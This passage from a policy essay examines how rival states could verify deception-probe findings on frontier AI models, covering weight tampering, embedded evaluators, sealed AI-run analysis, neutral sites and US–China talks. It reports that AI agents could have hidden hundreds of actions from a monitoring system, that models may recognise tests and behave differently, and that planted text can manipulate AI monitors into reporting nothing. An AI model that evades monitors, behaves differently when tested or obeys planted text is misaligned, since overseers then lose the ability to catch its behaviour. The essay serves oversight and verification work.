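With ten devices, that is 10%, and the host has a 90% chance of being caught. If the inspector supplies the devices, the host can protect itself in the same way by taking the unused ones apart. Both calculations assume that taking a device apart reveals any tampering.

That assumption is reasonable for a simple detector with an old, slow processor. It is much less reasonable for a server that can run a frontier model, because the server's chips are too complex to check for sabotage in this way. The parties could use a small, simple device for the final step of receiving the activations, calculating the score and switching on the light. But the activations would still come from the complicated server, and the device could not check whether they were real.

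### Where the warhead comparison fails

Inspectors can seal a warhead in a container, follow it through a building and watch someone take it apart, after which the host has one fewer warhead. Watching a host delete a model's weights gives less assurance, because the host may have other copies, and a seal on the inspected server can't show whether it does.

The host can also change software without leaving marks. For example, it could load the right file, pass the hash check, and then alter the weights in the server's memory. The checking software would have to check the memory again during and after the test. A developer may also replace its model or change the code around it within weeks, so a result can go out of date much sooner than a warhead count.

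Unlike plutonium, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. The isotope ratio has an agreed physical meaning, but nobody has shown that any probe measures deception as reliably as a detector measures plutonium. A correctly reported green light from a probe would therefore be weaker evidence than one from a plutonium detector.

AI inspectors have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, which is that they can use a hash to identify a model without seeing its weights. Nuclear inspectors have no equivalent, because a measurement detailed enough to identify a particular warhead would probably reveal secrets.

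### What embedded evaluators see

American developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host evaluators and give them the kind of access employees have. That month, Charnock and colleagues recommended that these evaluators have access to the relevant systems, documents and staff, stay continuously, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would also require a company to give a reason for refusing a request.

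They describe three subjects for the evaluators to start with: how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models have developed harmful tendencies. The last is closest to a probe finding. The evaluators could examine checkpoints from throughout a training run, because signs of scheming can appear during training but not be visible in the final model.

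In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks in July and August, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI accompanied them and lent them devices that never left the premises. The researchers read internal code and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

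The arrangements announced since then vary a good deal. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms from October, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's from November.

| Evaluator | What they can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Internal systems, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
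| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
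| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, including during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire is the only one of these whose announced task is to analyse a model's internals. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that Goodfire's staff will see internal signals from training runs. The article also relays a report that OpenAI had discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion. The arrangement shows that a developer will let outside interpretability researchers work on its unreleased models. But these researchers are there mostly to help the developer, so a rival government would not accept them as inspectors.

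OpenAI's evaluators also have less access than its employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to work more closely with the evaluators over time, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

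Anthropic's terms are more generous, and Reuters reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was removed. An inspector should ask for the same right to criticise redactions. But the ban on sharing details of the model's architecture would be a problem for a probe check, because the inspector has to know at least how many layers the model has and where in the model the recording is made.

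All these evaluators also rely on the company to be truthful about much of what they see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. They place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level. The embedded evaluators may since have gone somewhat further, but an inspector facing a hostile state would need assurance close to the highest level.

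### Letting an AI system do the exploring

The host might accept more exploration if no human saw the data. The two governments could put an AI system in a sealed machine with the model, the inspector's instructions and any relevant records. The system would train probes, read transcripts and try steering for as long as it needed, then report only whether the claim holds. Brundage and colleagues mention AI-run analysis as a possible way to examine information too sensitive to share.

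This would combine the flexibility of a visit with the secrecy of an information barrier. A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information, however many terabytes the system has read. If the machine is wiped afterward, the system also retains nothing it read.

The parties would first have to agree on which AI model does the investigating. The host would fear that a model supplied by the inspector was trained to pass on secrets, and the inspector would fear that one supplied by the host was trained to find nothing wrong. An open-weight model that both can examine is the natural compromise. But each side would need to check it for hidden loyalties, and current probes are bad at detecting concealed objectives. An open model may also be less capable than the model it investigates.

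The host controls most of what the system reads. It could plant text in the transcripts or code comments that persuades the system to report no problems. If the system uses an open model, the host could practise on its own copy until this worked. METR's visit to Anthropic suggests that this is a serious risk. The monitors there were also AI models reading other models' work, and basic manipulation reliably fooled them, even when METR had warned them about the attack.

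The parties could prepare five different models and draw lots to choose one after the host has supplied its data. A trick that works on only one of them would then succeed one time in five. But some tricks work on many models, so the protection could be much weaker.

AI systems also make ordinary mistakes on this kind of work. METR and Redwood Research had to use them to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries from the Hugging Face incident. The analysis cost roughly $400,000, and Charnock and colleagues describe the agents as often unreliable. The human investigators could at least look at the evidence and correct the agents, which an inspector who receives only a single word cannot do.

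A government is also unlikely to accuse a rival, or stop its own training, because of a verdict without reasons. The system could write a full explanation that stays in the machine, and the two sides could open agreed parts of it if they dispute the verdict. That would help with honest mistakes, but each part they open reveals more about the model. For now, the system would be more useful for searching widely and proposing one specific probe, layer and test set, which the inspector would then check with a fixed program and controls.

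### The host's country or a third country

The inspection room could be outside the host's country. Even a trillion weights fit on one or two ordinary drives, and a probe test needs only a few servers, so a courier could carry an encrypted copy to a small site in a neutral state.

| | Site in the host's country | Site in a third country |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay in the country | Travel as an encrypted copy |
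| Control of the building | The host, unless both sides guard it | The third state, unless both sides guard it |
| Inspector's prompts and probe | The host has many chances to record them | Safer from the host, less safe from the third state |
| Staff and live systems | Nearby, if the host allows access | Only the staff who travel, and no live systems |
| Link to the model in use | The inspector can choose a working server | Depends on earlier commitments and records |

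The first row probably matters most to the host. Once the drive crosses the border, the host has to trust the encryption, the courier and the guards, and a theft could not be undone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says such agreements are limited because a state that sends out something sensitive has to believe that the benefits justify the risk of misuse. A rich neutral country may also want a frontier model for itself.

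The third state's courts are another risk. Charnock and colleagues describe how an American federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's confidential report on a data breach. The host state would want a treaty that protects the site and its records from local courts and police, much as international law protects an embassy.

At a neutral site, the inspector works in a building that the host doesn't control, but loses much of the benefit of a visit. It can't examine the systems around the model or interview engineers who stayed at home. The host could rebuild some of those systems at the site, but Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders would struggle to verify that a copy matches the original, and that the copy would need constant updating. A copy of Anthropic's monitoring system, for example, might not have contained the flaw that METR found in the original.

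A third country therefore makes most sense for a re-run or replication, which needs only the weights, the probe and the data. A host that has announced a finding might risk sending these abroad, but one that denies a finding is much more likely to offer a room in its own country. The inspector should also prefer a room there for an independent rediscovery, provided the inspector can help guard it and choose the machines by lot.

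## Could governments do this today, and would they agree to it?

The United States could run a deception probe on many of the leading Chinese models today without permission, because anyone can download their weights, but China could not do the same with the leading American models, which are closed. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic competing with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

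### What open weights allow

An inspector who downloads a model has full white-box access to it on their own machines. They can change their method after each result, and the developer never learns which probe or questions they used. The work requires a moderate amount of computing power. The UK AI Security Institute's vLLM-Lens test on Kimi K2.5 used 16 H100 chips, so a model twice that size would need about 32 at the same precision.

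An inspector who downloads the published file can examine only that file, not a stronger model that the developer keeps to itself. If the suspect model were an unreleased Chinese one, American inspectors would face the same obstacle that Chinese inspectors face now.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If a dangerous trait emerges only in the most capable models, it will therefore probably appear first in a closed one. At present, that would most likely be an American model, which China cannot examine.

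### What governments have tested

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the American government. Its most recent joint work on a Chinese model is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service and four days before the planned release of the weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

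The institutes tested what the model could do, judging it by its outputs. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks. For that week, they were in much the same position as any inspector of a closed model.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published by Just Security, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. The reports cover security weaknesses and political alignment, and CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured capabilities and censorship. No American or British government assessment based on a Chinese model's internals is publicly known. The closest is the British test that ran lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, but only to measure the software's speed. Classified work may exist, since a government with a good probe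 would have little reason to publish it.

### Will Chinese models stay open?

For now they mostly are, but Beijing is developing export controls that could change that. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI.

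According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would restrict exports of weights and source code for models above certain thresholds. These include having two trillion weights, which Kimi K3 does, and ranking among the world's top ten models on measures such as performance. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Straits Times reports that the size threshold applies to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. But Shivam describes training on such data as a separate ground for control, which would extend the rules to more models.

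The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for exports of other open-source AI, so open releases could continue. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop open releases whenever it chose. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register any covered export before it happens, even while the ministry considers comments from the consultation, which ran until 15 November.

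The draft would also treat deploying a covered model overseas as an export, so sending an encrypted copy to a neutral country for inspection would probably require Beijing's approval even if the developer were willing. Shivam reports that ordinary access through an API or website would stay outside the rules. It is unclear whether that exemption would cover a service that returns activations.

### Cooperation among friends

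Governments that trust each other already do a lot of joint testing. According to Just Security, the United States and nine other governments share evaluation methods through an international network. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes a third joint exercise, in which national institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The summary mentions no work on model internals. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the British and American institutes tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

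In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit behind the enclave trials with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, for example for national security reasons (CAISI, 2026). Inspecting a rival state's model would require much of the same software.

But these arrangements protect secrets from accidents and commercial misuse. Participants don't have to assume that a partner will open the chip, fake the result or question the inspectors when they get home. A joint test can show that two institutes get the same number from the same model, but it provides very little evidence about whether either would accept a number from a rival.

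Researchers from rival states already have some contact. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus include staff from Huawei, Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute. They agree that research on managing AI risks is often in everyone's interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property", and they list secure access for independent third parties among their priorities. But a frontier model's weights are sensitive intellectual property, and the document describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

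### The US–China dialogue

The September announcement was modest. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The US calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue". In both versions, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents.

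*A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported before the November summit in Shenzhen that Bessent would meet Vice Premier He Lifeng to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and the emergency channel. It added that their earlier talks had produced few tangible results. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

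When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. It isn't clear whether the Shenzhen meetings counted as the exchange due by November, and no account of a separate session has come to light. The leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,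 tech disputes linger*.

The two governments' public agendas include neither verification nor access to models. The closest item is testing standards, but the governments can exchange testing methods without showing each other any model activations.

Whether the incident channel would carry a probe finding depends on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A finding of hidden deception would not qualify, because no harm has occurred yet. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes unexpected behaviour during AI research, which describes a probe finding much better. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies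 to report incidents, without which it might not know about the finding it was supposed to pass on.

### Why a host might refuse

American officials believe that Chinese companies copy American models. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* quotes Bessent telling Congress that distillation is "a polite scientific word for steal". Just Security reports a White House official's claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. An administration that believes this would find it hard to defend giving Chinese inspectors more access to the next model than paying customers get.

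A Chinese host would worry more about how Washington used the results. An article in Just Security proposes testing Chinese models to build the evidence for restricting them, and its author, who once led AI diplomacy at the State Department, also wants to "degrade" China's AI developers. This is one analyst's proposal, not American policy, but a Chinese official who read it would conclude that Washington could use a confirmed finding of deception to justify a trade ban.

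A clean result might not help the Chinese developer either. The article cites the American ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software, which was based on Russia's legal power over the company, regardless of how well the software worked. If the United States might ban a model because of who controls its developer, the developer has little to gain from passing a test.

A finding can also show a rival where a model is weak. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. An attacker who knew this could look for flaws in software written under those conditions, or try to insert such subjects into text the model reads. Internal findings could be even more useful to an attacker. If the inspector learns that a certain direction suppresses the model's refusals,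 or that certain cues make it suspect a test, it could try to exploit this in every system that uses the model. If the host's armed forces use the model, the host would want to fix the weakness before anyone else learned of it.

Inspectors have reasons to learn more than whether the claim is true. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may be a sensible way to win support for the talks in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too. An inspection would reveal far more than talks, including the model's rough size and the skill of the host's engineers.

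### Why a host might agree, or offer something smaller

A host that has announced a finding has reason to cooperate, but how much it will reveal depends on how seriously both sides take the danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states' incentives depend on how strongly they believe in the danger and on the gap between the leading countries. It assumes the United States leads by about seven months. The leading country has more secrets to lose in an inspection.

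A host may prefer to offer a limited check, such as one published probe on one model with a threshold the host chooses. It could then announce that foreign experts had found nothing. The American companies' embedded evaluators work under limits that each company negotiated, and a government would bargain harder. Before accepting such an offer, the inspector should make sure that some possible result would embarrass the host, because otherwise its participation would only give the host credibility.

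Refusing has a cost too, although at present the cost is small. Suppose the inspector sees a 50% chance that the model has the trait. A host with something to hide would refuse an inspection 95% of the time, and a host with nothing to hide would refuse 80% of the time, because it fears theft. Then

probability of the trait after a refusal = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

The inspector has learned almost nothing from the refusal. If a safer method cut the innocent host's refusals to 20%, the same calculation would give a 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%, chance that a host that refused was guilty. Methods that protect the weights are therefore useful even before anyone uses them, because they remove the innocent host's reason to refuse. The figures are invented, and a guilty host that expected to cheat successfully would accept more often, which would weaken the effect.

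### How soon could rivals do it?

People who think verification is feasible mostly argue that it doesn't require trust in the other side's hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, relies on recording a data centre's network traffic, much as Cankaya's design does. The paper also cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START as agreements that AI treaties could emulate.

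This literature more often includes conditions for when governments could do this than dates. The last column below is a rough judgement based on each technology's progress by late 2026, and it assumes that both governments want the check to work.

| Arrangement | Progress so far | What rivals would still need | Possible start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing a published model | The UK institute has run probes on Kimi K2.5 | Chips and a good probe | Now |
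| Agreed test in an enclave | Trials with a secret model's replies and with a public model's activations | A trial that combines the two, and guards on the machine | Within a year for a pilot among friends; later for rivals |
| Proof of a probe score | Fast proofs of replies up to 1,024 tokens | Longer texts, and a proof that ends in a probe | Perhaps one or two years |
| Network taps and a guarded cluster | A draft design and some working parts | Hardware that does not exist yet, and access to the host's data centres | Several years |
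| Chips that both states trust | Early research | New hardware and a way to check it for sabotage | Many years, if ever |

Political agreement could easily take longer than the technical work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, says that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical limits do. It does not cover how the United States and China would verify each other, or what should happen after one of them detects a violation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up.

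*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises a different worry, that states could misuse verification tools and that research on these tools could help evaders. But a host's own researchers could probably work out much of what they would learn from the literature on probes, and an inspector needs published error rates to convince anyone else of its results.

Time matters most if the two states have already agreed to pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models such an agreement and finds that rivals can sustain it as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project can reach the frozen frontier faster and faster, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, the agreement holds until month 18.9.

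Gan's model is about monitoring in general, but a simplified version shows why a slow inspection would be a problem. Suppose a secret project would take 12 months with today's computing power, and that computing power doubles every year. After t years of pause, the project would take

12 / 2ᵗ months

If confirming a suspicion and responding takes five months, the other side can still react in time for about the first 15 months of the pause. If the two governments cut the response time to two and a half months, the pause remains safe for about 27 months. Each halving of the response time adds another year, so governments that expect to rely on inspections should agree on the probe, the threshold and the rules of access before they stop training.

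The two governments could rehearse with public models. Each could nominate one, perhaps Kimi K3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and both could run the same probes on their own machines and compare the scores. Neither would have to reveal any weights, and the exercise would fit Bessent's description of the talks as an exchange of testing practices. It would show whether the two governments can agree on labels, controls and what counts as a failed replication. George Chen, a consultant, made a similar point about trade when he told The Straits Times in Shenzhen that both sides may want to start with something fairly easy and build trust from there.
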